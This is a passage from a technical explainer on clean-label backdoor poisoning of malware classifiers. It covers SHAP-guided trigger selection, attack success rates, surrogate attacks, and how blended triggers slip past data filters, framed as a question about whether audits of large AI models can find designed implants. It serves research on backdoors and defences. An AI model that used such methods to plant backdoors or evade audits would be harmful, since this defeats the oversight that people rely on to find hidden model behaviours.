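# Explanation-guided clean-label backdoors as evidence that implants can be designed to evade audits

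## Malware classifiers, backdoors and feature attributions

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model that changes the model's output when the input contains a particular pattern. The model works as it should on all other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss the rule. In 2020 a group of security researchers reported using an explanation tool to help design backdoors for programs that detect malware. Such a tool scores how far each part of an input pushed a model towards its decision. People who audit large AI models for hidden behaviours also use explanation tools, though of other kinds. The 2020 result raises the question of whether an audit that depends on explanation tools can be trusted.

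Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) described the attack in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference the following year. The models they attacked are far simpler than a chatbot. Each takes a list of numbers describing a file and returns a score for how likely the file is to be malicious. Much of what made the attack possible was the way security companies gather their training data.

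### Where the training data comes from

A static malware classifier evaluates a program from its file's structure and metadata, without running it. Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues explain in *FDM* (2026) that dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox or debugger and records what it does. Static checks are fast and can stop a file before it does any damage, so they often serve as the first line of defence on a user's machine.

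Severi and colleagues estimate that such a classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless files are especially hard to cover because they include custom programs that few people outside one company run, many versions of each popular application, and software built with different compilers. Security companies therefore often rely on crowdsourced threat feeds, to which anyone can send files, and may add a smaller set that their own staff have vetted.

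VirusTotal is the feed that recurs throughout this research. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, any user can upload a file from a web browser, which VirusTotal can check with more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services. The submitter and the companies behind the scanners get the basic results, which the companies use to improve their products. Paying customers may also get the files themselves.

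The scanners' verdicts are also used as labels, because files arrive too fast to label by hand. The testing institute AV-TEST registers over 450,000 new malicious or potentially unwanted programs every day (AV-TEST, *Malware*), and even a well-trained analyst can need a long time to decide whether a single file is malicious (Anderson and Roth, 2018, *EMBER*).

EMBER is a public dataset of features from 1.1 million Windows files, 800,000 of them labeled. It does not include the files themselves. An updated version, EMBER 2018, followed, and *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor that covers 3.2 million files in six formats.

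Both teams labelled files by counting antivirus verdicts. Anderson and Roth treated a file as benign if no vendor on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if more than 40 did. This rule favours clear-cut cases, and they describe their own dataset as relatively easy. Joyce and colleagues required only five antivirus products with no known ties to one another to flag a file as malware. They also made sure that every apparently benign file had been scanned again at least 30 days after its first upload, since scanners are often slow to detect new malware, and discarded files that stayed ambiguous.

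Before training, software turns each file into a fixed-length list of numbers called features. Some come from information that a Windows program file must contain about its structure, such as its size, the number of functions it imports from system libraries, and the size of each section. Others are statistics, such as how often each byte value occurs or how many readable strings the file contains. Names have no natural numeric form, so the EMBER code hashes them into a fixed number of bins. The original EMBER list has 2,351 entries per file.

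A common model for such lists is an ensemble of decision trees, which adds up the outputs of many small yes-or-no flowcharts. Anderson and Roth found in 2018 that one of these, with default settings, beat a neural network that read the raw bytes. In *EXE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Windows malware detectors, models using hand-built features still did better than deep learning on almost all measures. Deep learning rivalled them on accuracy, but most deep models held up worse against small changes to a file or the passage of time.

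Malware authors keep changing their programs, so the files that reach a classifier drift away from those in its training set, a problem called concept drift. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection with language models, cites evidence that malware developers often upload early versions to public scanners, read the results and alter the code until nothing flags it. The usual countermeasure is to retrain the classifier periodically, after experts label a batch of new files.

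*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) measured how much retraining helps four types of model tell pairs of Android malware families apart as the malware changes. Without retraining, the best type averaged 84% accuracy; with retraining on every new batch, even the worst averaged 93%. The absolute figures are probably too high, because the study had too few samples to avoid tuning on the test data. Accuracy seems to decay more slowly on a different task, classifying Windows files as malicious or benign. Joyce and colleagues tested a classifier on files from the twelve weeks after its training data ended and found it still accurate, though clearly weaker on malware families that were new to it.

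Vhito and colleagues describe modern endpoint products in which the vendor regularly sends every protected machine an updated model along with the latest malware signatures. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues observe in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) that retraining gives attackers an opening. An attacker who missed the last training set can try to poison the next one.

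### Why the poisoned files carry correct labels

Poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns, and poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls the labels can mark malware as harmless. An outsider who uploads files to a threat feed chooses what is in them, but dozens of separately built scanners label them. Severi and colleagues consider it impossible for an attacker to control these scanners.

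Clean-label poisoning adds altered examples to the training data while keeping every label correct. The attacker adds a chosen pattern to harmless programs and uploads them. Scanners correctly label them benign. A security company collects them with millions of other files and retrains its classifier, which learns to associate the pattern with harmless software. The attacker can then put the same pattern into malware to try to get it past the classifier. Rechecking the labels of the poisoned files would not expose the attack, because they are all correct.

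Outsiders do have some influence over labels. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, made harmless Android apps that about 20 scanners, on average, flagged as malicious. Poisoning 1% of a detector's training set with these mislabelled apps cut its performance by 15% in the range where false alarms have to stay rare, and poisoning 0.015% was enough to make a detector flag one particular harmless app. But this kind of spoofing only gets harmless software blocked. A malware author wants a backdoor that lets malware through, which requires examples labelled "benign".

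An attacker could perhaps get real malware into the feed under a benign label for a while. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no scanner on VirusTotal flagged at first but that later scans detected. A company that trained on first-day verdicts would have treated those files as benign. Waiting a month and scanning again removes at least the files that scanners eventually catch. An attacker whose malware already gets past every scanner also has less need of a backdoor.

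Manipulated files have reached the feeds and received labels on VirusTotal. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has a record credited to researchers at the security company McAfee about copies of one piece of ransomware that someone had mutated with an automatic code-altering tool. Some of the copies would not run, yet they still received the label of the original family. Because the files were labelled as malicious, the case is not a precedent for a clean-label backdoor.

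### What counts as a successful backdoor

The pattern that activates a backdoor is called the trigger. In image recognition, where backdoor research began, it can be a small patch of pixels. In a malware classifier, it is a set of features with chosen values, which Utomo and colleagues write as feature-value pairs (f₁ and v₁, f₂ and v₂, and so on). A file carries the trigger only if it matches every pair.

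Severi and colleagues state the attacker's goal by comparing two classifiers, a clean one F and a backdoored one F_b, each of which returns 0 for benign and 1 for malicious. Write X for ordinary files and X_b for malware that carries the trigger. The ideal backdoor then satisfies three conditions:

F_b(X) = F(X)  and  F(X_b) = 1  and  F_b(X_b) = 0

The first requirement hides the backdoor, because the two classifiers agree on everything a tester is likely to try. The second requires the clean classifier to catch the malware even with the trigger in place, so that any evasion results from the poisoning and not from the trigger alone.

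Researchers measure the third condition with the attack success rate. This is the share of malware detected by a clean model that the backdoored model labels benign once the trigger is added. If the clean model detects 1,000 malicious files and the backdoored model labels 800 of them benign with the trigger, the rate is 80%. Severi and colleagues instead report the backdoored model's accuracy on those files with the trigger, which would be 20% here, so a low number in their results means a strong attack.

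A second measure, poison recall, is the share of poisoned training examples that a defender's data filter finds before training. Poisoning 1% of the 600,000 labelled training files in the original EMBER dataset would mean altering 6,000 of them. A filter that found 5,400 of these would have a poison recall of 90%, and the 600 it missed might or might not be enough to install the backdoor.

The two numbers need to be read together. Utomo and colleagues point out that an attack with a very high success rate can still fail if a filter removes most of the poisoned files before retraining. Poison recall doesn't account for clean files that the filter removes, so a filter that discarded the whole training set would score 100%. Those lost clean files must be counted separately. The measure is also useful only to someone who holds the training data. Someone who has only the finished model needs a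 model-level detector, which examines the model itself and reports whether it contains a backdoor.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Severi and colleagues chose a trigger's features and values using feature attribution, which scores how far each input feature pushed a model's output up or down. They used SHAP, a family of attribution methods that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. A player's contribution may depend on who else was playing, so Shapley values average it over the possible groups of other players. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output for one particular file.

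Let n be the number of features, and let v(S) be the output to expect from the model when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first is a weight: if the features become known one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. So the Shapley value is the average change that a feature makes, taken over all possible orders.

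For example, a classifier with two features, A and B, might give a file a malware score of 0.50 with neither feature known, 0.70 with only A known, 0.40 with only B known and 0.65 with both known. Each feature's attribution is its effect on the score, averaged over the two orders in which the features can be revealed.

| Order | Change when A becomes known | Change when B becomes known |
|---|---|---|
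| A, then B | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05 |
| B, then A | 0.65 − 0.40 = +0.25 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average | +0.225 | −0.075 |

A gets +0.225 and B gets −0.075. They sum to +0.15, the difference between the starting score of 0.50 and the final score of 0.65. The averaging matters because A adds more once B is known than it does alone, so either order by itself would credit the features differently.

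The sign gives the direction. In the malware setting a positive value means that the feature pushed this file's score towards "malicious", and a negative value means a push towards "benign". The size gives the strength of the push: A pushed three times as hard as B pulled back. Severi and colleagues work with log-odds, a rescaled probability, where the example uses a plain score, but the reading is the same. (They write that the attributions add up to the model's output. Strictly, the starting value has to go into the sum as well.)

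An attribution applies to one file, and the same feature can push the classifier's score in the opposite direction in a file whose other features differ. Summing a feature's attributions over many files gives a rough idea of its overall weight and direction. Severi, Meyer and colleagues describe this use in the slides *Poisoning static malware classification*. An attribution near zero is harder to interpret, because the feature may have no effect, or it may raise the score in some orders of adding features and lower it in others, so that the effects cancel in the average.

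Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. The attributions and the starting value must sum to the output. A missing feature must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of these methods, adds that the result holds only after someone has fixed v, which means deciding what counts as an "unknown" feature.

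Most classifiers cannot accept a missing value, so the attribution tool has to fill it in. It can average over files that share the known values, or it can draw the missing values from the data at large, as if features were independent. The second method is easier to compute, but it can produce files that could not exist, such as one with more writable sections than total sections. Two analysts who choose different methods can get different attributions for the same model and file.

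Calculating Shapley values exactly is infeasible for a real malware classifier. With EMBER's 2,351 features, the number of possible feature sets has more than 700 digits. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists the main shortcuts, the estimators that make SHAP a family of methods. KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs and doesn't require access to its internals. Other versions exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. For a linear model that treats its features as independent, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average.

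### Audits of large models

An audit here means an investigation to find out whether a model has hidden behaviours, without the investigators being told what they are. The behaviour might be a backdoor with a fixed trigger, or something broader, such as a hidden aim that shapes many of the model's answers. If someone put it there on purpose, it is an implanted behaviour, and that person is the implanter. Researchers have already audited language models with known implants to see whether investigators could find them.

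The tools in those audits differ from SHAP in where they look. SHAP relates a model's inputs to its output, and KernelSHAP can do so without opening the model at all. An interpretability tool, as the term is used for large models, reads the model's internal activity or its weights to work out what they represent or compute. Four kinds matter most for the question of hidden behaviours:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to test whether that activity carries a particular piece of information.
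- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks internal activity down into a few active components at a time, drawn from a large learned set, in the hope that each component matches a recognisable concept.
- Comparison with a base version sets a model beside the one its developers started from and looks for what later training changed in the weights or the activity.
- Tools that put internal activity into words take a snapshot of that activity and produce a description, or answers to questions about it, in ordinary language.

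## How attributions guide the choice of a trigger

In an explanation-guided attack, the attacker uses feature attributions to find where a classifier's decision is easy to change, and places the trigger there. After choosing the trigger's features and their values, the attacker no longer needs the attributions, and the poisoning proceeds as it would with any other trigger. The term "explanation-guided" therefore doesn't imply that the trigger is designed to fool explanation tools.

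The choice of trigger matters because a classifier weighs it against everything else in the file. Malware with an eight-feature trigger still has more than 2,300 other features, many of which may point towards "malicious", and the poisoned training files have to teach the classifier that the trigger outweighs those features. Severi and colleagues describe this as a contest between groups of training files. The poisoned files form a dense cluster in a place determined by the trigger, and the classifier shifts its decision boundary, the dividing line between benign and malicious, to fit them. Ordinary files nearby pull the boundary back. More poisoned files help the attacker, and so does a trigger that places them where there are few ordinary files or where the classifier was already unsure.

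### Two places to put a trigger

One strategy is to overwhelm weak evidence near the decision boundary. Suppose that a feature value occurs in only 20 training files, 10 benign and 10 malicious, so it doesn't help the classifier distinguish between the two. If an attacker adds 6,000 poisoned benign files with that value to the training set, 6,010 of the 6,020 files that have it are now benign, and the value looks like a near-perfect sign of harmless software. Adding the same number of files would barely affect a value that already occurs in 30,000 benign files and 20,000 malicious ones, raising the benign share from 60% to 64%.

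To choose a trigger, Severi and colleagues add up the absolute values of each feature's attributions over the whole dataset and pick the features with the largest totals, which are the ones the model relies on most. They then choose values for these features that have so far had little influence on the model in either direction. One version picks rare values, which requires no attributions. Another picks more common values with attributions close to zero.

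The other strategy, blending, places the trigger in a region of feature space that the model already classifies as benign. The sign of the attributions matters here, because the attacker looks for features and values that push many files towards "benign". The attacker adds each one only in a combination already found in real benign files. On Windows files, hundreds or thousands of ordinary programs shared the finished trigger, even when it had as many as 32 features, whereas triggers from the weak-evidence strategy stopped matching any real file after three or four. Blending makes the trigger stand out less, but the poisoned files have somewhat less influence on the model because they compete with many ordinary ones.

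Both strategies treat summed attributions as a map of the decision boundary. Severi and colleagues offer this as one interpretation of SHAP values, and it isn't a mathematical result. An attribution describes what a feature does in a trained model, while the attacker wants to know how the model would change if it were trained on different data. Attributions could have been a poor guide to that change, so the case for using them rests on experiments.

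### Success rates against Windows malware classifiers

Severi and colleagues attacked two classifiers trained on EMBER's 600,000 labelled files. One was an ensemble of decision trees built with LightGBM, and the other was a four-layer neural network.

In the most favourable setting, the attacker knows the model and its training data and can set any of the 2,351 features to any value found in benign files. With an eight-feature trigger and 1% of the training data poisoned (6,000 files), the weak-evidence strategy succeeded 97.2% of the time against LightGBM. Its success rate fell to 69% with a quarter as many poisoned files, and to 60% with a four-feature trigger and 1% poisoned. The blending strategy succeeded 76% of the time with eight features and 99.9% with sixteen. Accuracy on ordinary files stayed at about 98.6% throughout, and the false-alarm rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points,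 so routine testing would have found nothing unusual.

The neural network was more resistant to small triggers. At 1% poisoning, the blending strategy succeeded 89% of the time with 16 features and 99% with 128. With 16 features, the weak-evidence strategy's success rate fell from 79% at 0.5% poisoning to 63% at 1% and 46% at 2%. If poisoning worked simply by making a cluster denser until the boundary moved, more of it should have helped. Severi and colleagues observe that trigger size mattered more than the amount of poison for this network, but they don't explain why more poison lowered the success rate.

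A real attacker cannot freely set most of these features. Many are hashed, which makes it very hard to set a particular entry to a chosen value, and others depend on one another. After discarding those, Severi and colleagues had 17 features that they could control in Windows programs. Attacks on LightGBM then succeeded less often, although the paper is inconsistent about how much less. Severi and colleagues call the decline slight, but in the baseline runs for testing defences, the weak-evidence strategy succeeded only 44% of the time at 1% poisoning, and the blending strategy 17%. Doubling the poison to 2% brought success back to roughly the level of an unconstrained attacker at 1%.

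### Attacking without the real model

An attacker outside the security company usually won't have a copy of its classifier, but can train a surrogate, a stand-in model that does the same job with the same features. The attacker then calculates attributions on the surrogate and uses the resulting trigger against the real classifier. Severi and colleagues tried this with the neural network and LightGBM, using each as the surrogate for the other. They also tested an attacker who could send files to the real model and read its scores but could not look inside it, which is enough access to calculate attributions with KernelSHAP.

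The table gives the success rates against LightGBM with 1% of the training data poisoned.

| Features the attacker can set | Access to the real model | Strategy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, 8 in the trigger | Full | Weak evidence | 97% |
| Any, 16 in the trigger | Full | Blending | 99.9% |
| Any, 16 in the trigger | None (surrogate) | Blending | 82% |
| 17 editable features | Full | Weak evidence | 44% |
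| 17 editable features | Full | Blending | 17% |
| 17 editable features | Queries only | Weak evidence | 55% |
| 17 editable features | None (surrogate) | Best in earlier surrogate tests | 45% |
| 17 editable features | None (surrogate), and a fifth of the training data | Blending | 11% |

Losing control over the features hurt the attacker far more than losing access to the model. With 17 editable features, a surrogate did about as well as the real model had done in the defence runs. The neural network gave a similar figure, 43%, when the attacker had only a surrogate. The 55% for query access is higher than the 44% for full access, but the two numbers come from separate experiments, and Severi and colleagues describe the query-only attacker as slightly weaker. It seems safest to say that the weak-evidence strategy works about half the time under these limits.

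Most of the drop to 11% in the last row probably comes from the strategy rather than from having little data. Blending reached only 17% with full access and all the data. In a separate test with free choice of features, the weak-evidence strategy lost only about four percentage points when the attacker had a fifth of the training data. With four times as much poison, the attacker in the last row reached about 40%.

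*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that whether an attack carries over from one model to another depends on how complex the target model is and how closely the surrogate aligns with it. That work dealt with poisoning meant to degrade a model's overall accuracy, so it applies to backdoors only by analogy. A backdoor may not need as close a match between the two models, because the victim trains its own model on the poisoned files. The surrogate has to identify roughly the right features, but it doesn't have to make the same predictions on individual files.

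The attack also worked on other file types. With 30-feature triggers from the blending strategy, Severi and colleagues reached 79% against a PDF classifier at 1.5% poisoning and 57% against an Android classifier at 2%. In both cases, they changed only features they could alter in real files.

### Whether the attacker needs SHAP

Every strategy in the 2020 malware study used SHAP to choose the features. None chose them at random or with a simpler measure, so the success rates show that attributions are sufficient for choosing features, but not that they are necessary.

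Three years later, some of the same researchers made the comparison on a related problem. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) used another clean-label attack against models that sort network traffic, for example into normal traffic and traffic from a botnet, a group of hijacked computers. The models use summaries of connections, such as how many bytes a machine sent within 30 seconds. The researchers chose eight features for the trigger in four ways: with SHAP, with each of two measures from a plain decision tree, and at random.

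A decision tree offers a cheap measure of importance because of how it grows. At each step, it splits the data on whichever feature best separates the classes. One way to judge a split is by entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a group in which a share p of the records is malicious, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A feature's information gain is the fall in average entropy when the tree splits on that feature. Suppose half of 100 traffic records are malicious, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Splitting them by bytes sent might produce two groups of 50, one 90% malicious and the other 10%. Each group has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The other tree measure, Gini impurity, works the same way but uses a different formula for uncertainty. The attacker can calculate both from a labelled sample of traffic, without querying the victim's model.

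On the main botnet dataset, the entropy measure gave the best average results against both an ensemble of decision trees and a neural network. Against the ensemble, the attack's success rate reached 70% with 0.1% of the training data poisoned, and 95% with 1%. SHAP did well on some tasks, especially telling one kind of application from another, but on average it was no better than the tree measures. Random choice sometimes picked useful features, but its results were erratic and worse overall.

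Results in this comparison varied a good deal between runs, and triggers that involved more connections tended to succeed more often, so some of the differences between methods may come from trigger size. That makes it hard to argue that entropy is better than SHAP, but the finding that SHAP has no clear advantage doesn't depend on entropy being better.

The network-flow results suggest that a security company would do little to hinder an attacker by withholding attributions, keeping its explanation tools private and limiting how often outsiders can query its model. Any accurate classifier has to rely on features that separate the classes, and an attacker can find those in the data. Severi and colleagues gave their network attacker about 15% of the traffic from one recording period, and a decision tree fitted to that traffic was enough to identify such features. Secrecy might do more for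 a model that relied on its own quirks, which the attacker's data wouldn't reveal.

SHAP may also add little to the choice of values. Utomo and colleagues used the same SHAP-chosen features throughout and varied only the values, poisoning 1% of the training data each time. On EMBER 2018, rare values succeeded 78% of the time and SHAP-guided ones 70%, a gap well within the variation between runs. On 64-bit Windows files from EMBER2024, both succeeded only about 15% of the time when the poisoned benign files were chosen at random, but about 99% of the time when the researchers chose benign files that resembled malware. In the 2020 malware study, SHAP-guided values did better than rare ones against LightGBM with eight features, 97% to 85%, but the gap almost disappeared with sixteen.

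The part of an input that an explanation ranks as most important can be a poor place for a trigger. In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) studied models that classify graphs, which are networks of linked items, such as molecules. They used an explanation tool to rank the parts of each graph by importance. In most of their tests, a trigger in the least important part worked about as well as one in a random position, and a trigger in the most important part did worse. They suggest that overwriting the most informative part makes the classes harder to tell apart, leaving the model less capacity to learn the trigger. Their attacker also changed the labels of the poisoned graphs. That probably makes a trigger easier to learn in any position, so position may matter more in a clean-label attack.

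*Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on EMBER whose trigger was chosen without attributions. It needed much more poison than the earlier SHAP-guided attack, but this may be more because its trigger had to work in real programs from the start than because it did without SHAP. Hiding a single chosen piece of malware from LightGBM completely required poisoning 8.7% of the training data on average, and lowering its detection rate to 50% required 4.1%. The paper reports that when both attacks had to use triggers that work in real programs, the new attack beat the SHAP-guided one by 16% at 4% poisoning.

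### What the attacker still has to know

All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses. A surrogate can stand in for the model, but it has to read files in the same way. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) tried to disguise malware using one kind of change designed against models that read a file's raw bytes. These changes fooled a classifier based on EMBER features only 0.3% of the time, which they attributed to the mismatch between the two ways of reading a file. The experiment tested attempts to evade a trained model, so it doesn't measure how well a backdoor would transfer, but it shows how badly a surrogate with the wrong features can mislead an attacker.

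The network-flow study includes a more direct test. Instead of fixed statistics, the victim used features that a neural network learned by compressing and reconstructing the traffic. The attack succeeded less than 7% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned, and only 63% of the time with 10% poisoned. The researchers also changed how they grouped the connections, so the learned features may not account for the whole drop. Still, hiding or changing the features looks like a better protection than hiding the explanations. It would not fully protect malware detectors, because anyone can guess many of their features from the standard structure of a Windows file.

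Another difficulty is that an attacker can choose feature values that no working file could have, which Dolejš and colleagues call the inverse-feature mapping problem. The Windows success rates above are for edited EMBER feature lists, not edited programs. Utomo and colleagues did not put their triggers into real programs.

In a separate test on real files, Severi and colleagues tried to add the LightGBM trigger to 100 benign programs and 100 pieces of malware, then ran the results in a sandbox. Seventy-five of the benign programs could take the trigger, and the sandbox still classified all of them as benign, as a clean-label attack requires. Only 47 of the malware samples took the trigger and still behaved maliciously. An attacker who can pick from many benign programs can tolerate the failures when poisoning, but they are a bigger problem for someone who wants to protect one particular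 piece of malware.

Shapira and colleagues went further and called the attack irrelevant to many real cases because it assumes adjustable features. That seems too strong given the sandbox test and the results with 17 features, though it is a fair criticism of the 97% figure. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), which describes another backdoor for malware classifiers, reports that its triggers still worked after the researchers built them into actual software code, so backdoors of this general kind are not confined to feature lists.

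Dolejš and colleagues also found that poisoned files with correct labels left a detector's performance stable. This result does not count against clean-label attacks in general, because their poisoned files were malware, correctly labeled "malicious", and had no trigger. The researchers were trying to make the detector miss more malware overall, which a clean-label backdoor does not do.

The amount of poison needed is a more serious obstacle. One per cent of a commercial training set would be 100,000 to several million files, based on Severi and colleagues' estimate of the set's size. Shapira and colleagues' attack needs a larger share. They expect complete success to take a few million files, and have large companies or states in mind as the attackers. None of these studies poisoned a commercial classifier.

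## What it takes for a trigger to blend in with benign data, and what it costs

A trigger blends in when many untouched benign files already match every one of its feature-value pairs. A trigger made of common values can still stand out if those values rarely occur together.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) studies image classifiers and treats a trigger as one more feature of the data, like a cat's ears or a patch of sky. A feature's support is the set of training examples that contain it. A trigger's support consists of the poisoned examples plus any clean ones that happen to contain it, and a trigger with many clean matches is hard to tell from an ordinary feature.

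### How density hides the poison and weakens the backdoor

Take 10,000 clean benign files and 100 poisoned ones. Suppose that the trigger has three values, that each occurs in 1% of the clean files, and that the values are independent of one another. The expected number of clean files with all three is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

so practically every match is a poisoned file. A defender who stumbled on the combination could delete all 100 matches and lose nothing.

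Now suppose the attacker picks values that are more common and tend to occur together, and 400 clean files have all three. Only 100 of the 500 matching files are then poisoned. Even a defender who knew the exact trigger would have to throw away four clean files for every poisoned one, or find some other way to tell them apart.

Those 400 clean files also weaken the attack. Adding another 100 benign files hardly changes what the classifier learns about the combination, just as with a single value that is already common. The rare combination has no other training examples, so the classifier learns about it only from the 100 added files, all of which are benign.

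The blended triggers in the 2020 malware study fall between these two cases. Hundreds or thousands of clean files matched them, but poisoning 1% of the training set meant adding 6,000 poisoned files, so these probably made up most of the matches. If 1,000 clean files matched a trigger, the attack would make that combination seven times as common. A defender with an older, trusted collection of benign files could notice the increase by counting, but only after working out which combination to count.

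Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, give good evidence that a backdoor is weaker when its trigger has to use values from denser parts of the data. They first built triggers from values in the emptiest parts. Against a neural network trained on EMBER, 30 poisoned files, or 0.01% of the benign training files, got more than 99% of malware past the classifier. They then removed the empty parts by merging each feature's rare values into more common neighbouring ones before training. Although the attacker knew about this change and could plan around it, 2,000 poisoned files got only 59% of malware through. The defence also raised the share of benign files wrongly flagged from about 0.5% to 0.7%.

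Empty regions helped the attacker less against LightGBM, the tree-based classifier. Tian and colleagues designed the attack on a neural network and then used it against LightGBM, where it was fairly weak and triggers made of sparse values did no better than the others. They attributed this to how decision trees split data into if-then rules.

Their experiments also suggest that part of a blended trigger's success can be plain evasion, because blending moves malware into a region that the classifier already classifies as benign. They rebuilt the blended triggers with a free choice of features and added them to malware without poisoning anything. With 16 features, a clean neural network classified 81% of the malware as benign. Triggers from the weak-evidence strategy never got malware past the clean network. The 89% that Severi and colleagues reached against their own neural network with a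 trigger of the same size may therefore owe a good deal to evasion. To that extent, the attack fails one condition for an ideal backdoor, that a clean classifier should still catch the malware. Evasion can't have contributed much when the attacker could edit only 17 features, because the blended trigger then succeeded only about 17% of the time even with poisoning.

### Three data filters against the same attacks

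Severi and colleagues tested three data filters against those 17-feature attacks, with 6,000 poisoned files each time. The filters worked on the classifier's 32 most important features.

An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data on a random feature at a random value until every file is alone. Files that separate after few splits are unusual, and the filter removes them. The method relies on anomalies being few and different from normal data, as *Anomaly detection using isolation* (Liu, 2017) describes. Blended poison is meant to resemble normal data.

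The spectral-signature filter comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It takes all the examples with one label and finds the direction v in which they vary most. With rᵢ for the list of numbers that represents example i, and r̄ for the average of those lists, each example gets the score

scoreᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

which measures how far it lies from the average along that direction. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains the model again.

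The third filter uses a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN to group files that lie close together. Poisoned files share many values, so they might form an unusually tight group. The filter removes files from each group with a probability that depends on how tight the group is.

The results against LightGBM were as follows.

| Trigger values | Success before filtering | Filter | Poisoned files removed, of 6,000 | Benign files removed | Success after filtering |
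|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 41% | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 1% |
| Rare | 41% | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 29% |
| Rare | 41% | Clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 26% |
| More common, little influence | 44% | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 1% |
| More common, little influence | 44% | Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 33% |
| More common, little influence | 44% | Clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 29% |
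| Blended | 17% | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 16% |
| Blended | 17% | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 21% |
| Blended | 17% | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 16% |

(The spectral-signature filter removed about 45,000 benign files however much poison it found, so that column probably includes the poisoned files, which are benign too.)

A filter that deleted files at random would also remove some poison, so these counts should be compared with chance. In the blended case, the isolation forest removed about 3% of the roughly 300,000 benign files and 3% of the poison, no better than chance. The clustering filter did worse than chance against the blended trigger, removing 38% of the benign files and 27% of the poison, but roughly twice as well as chance against the other two triggers. Even on the conspicuous poison, the spectral-signature filter did hardly better than chance, removing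 15% of the benign files and 16% of the poison.

If nobody filters the data, blending cuts the attack's success rate by more than half. After the isolation forest has run, the blended trigger is the most effective, succeeding 16% of the time compared with about 1% for the other two. An attacker who expects a filter like this one has a clear reason to accept the weaker backdoor.

The isolation forest followed the same pattern on the neural network, finding all of the conspicuous poison but only 175 of the 6,000 blended files. The other filters produced some odd results. Clustering removed about half of the poison with rare values, yet the attack's success rate rose from 59% to 65%. That fits the earlier finding that more poison sometimes weakened the attack on this network. The spectral-signature filter found only 15% of the blended poison, yet the success rate fell from 15% to 3%. Severi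 and colleagues don't explain either result, and differences between training runs may account for some of it. The share of poison a filter finds is therefore an imperfect guide to whether it will stop an attack.

The isolation forest's perfect score also depended on the reduction to 32 features. On the full feature list, it found only about 1% of the poisoned Windows files, probably because the editable features make up less than 1% of the 2,351 in the EMBER list, so a random split seldom uses one. It found none of the poison in the Android data and 12.5% in the PDF data.

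The reduction helps only if the defender keeps the trigger's features. Severi and colleagues assumed the defender knows that the attacker will target the most relevant features, but an attacker who picks features for their sparsity doesn't have to target those. In Android tests by Tian and colleagues, the trigger's features stayed outside the 100 most benign-leaning features even after the poisoning.

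On the Windows data, their isolation forest removed 6,839 clean files and none of the 30 poisoned ones. Another filter, which clusters training files by the network's internal activity, removed 39,343 clean files and two poisoned ones. They describe running the isolation forest with default parameters and don't mention reducing the features first, so it may have failed more because of this setup than because there was so little poison. Either way, their triggers came from the sparsest parts of the data and still got past these filters, so a trigger doesn't have to be in a dense region to evade them.

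A defender could probably spot much of the conspicuous poison without a filter. When the attacker could set any feature, a clean neural network often misclassified nearly all of the benign files that carried a conspicuous trigger. Blended triggers changed its accuracy on benign files by about 0.3 percentage points. A security company that ran its current model over newly collected benign files might see a burst of false alarms from conspicuous triggers, but would see almost none from blended ones.

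### Reducing the cost of blending in

In 2026, Utomo and colleagues looked for values that would hide the trigger without weakening it so much. They tested eight ways to choose values, including rare and SHAP-guided ones, for 17 features in EMBER 2018 and 19 in EMBER2024. They trained on a fifth of the labelled data and again poisoned either random benign files or benign files that resembled malware.

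The table gives the attack success rate followed by the isolation forest's poison recall, both in per cent, for four of the eight methods.

| How the attacker chose the values | EMBER 2018, random files | EMBER 2018, malware-like files | EMBER2024, random files | EMBER2024, malware-like files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 77.7 / 100 | 97.9 / 100 | 15.7 / 100 | 99.1 / 100 |
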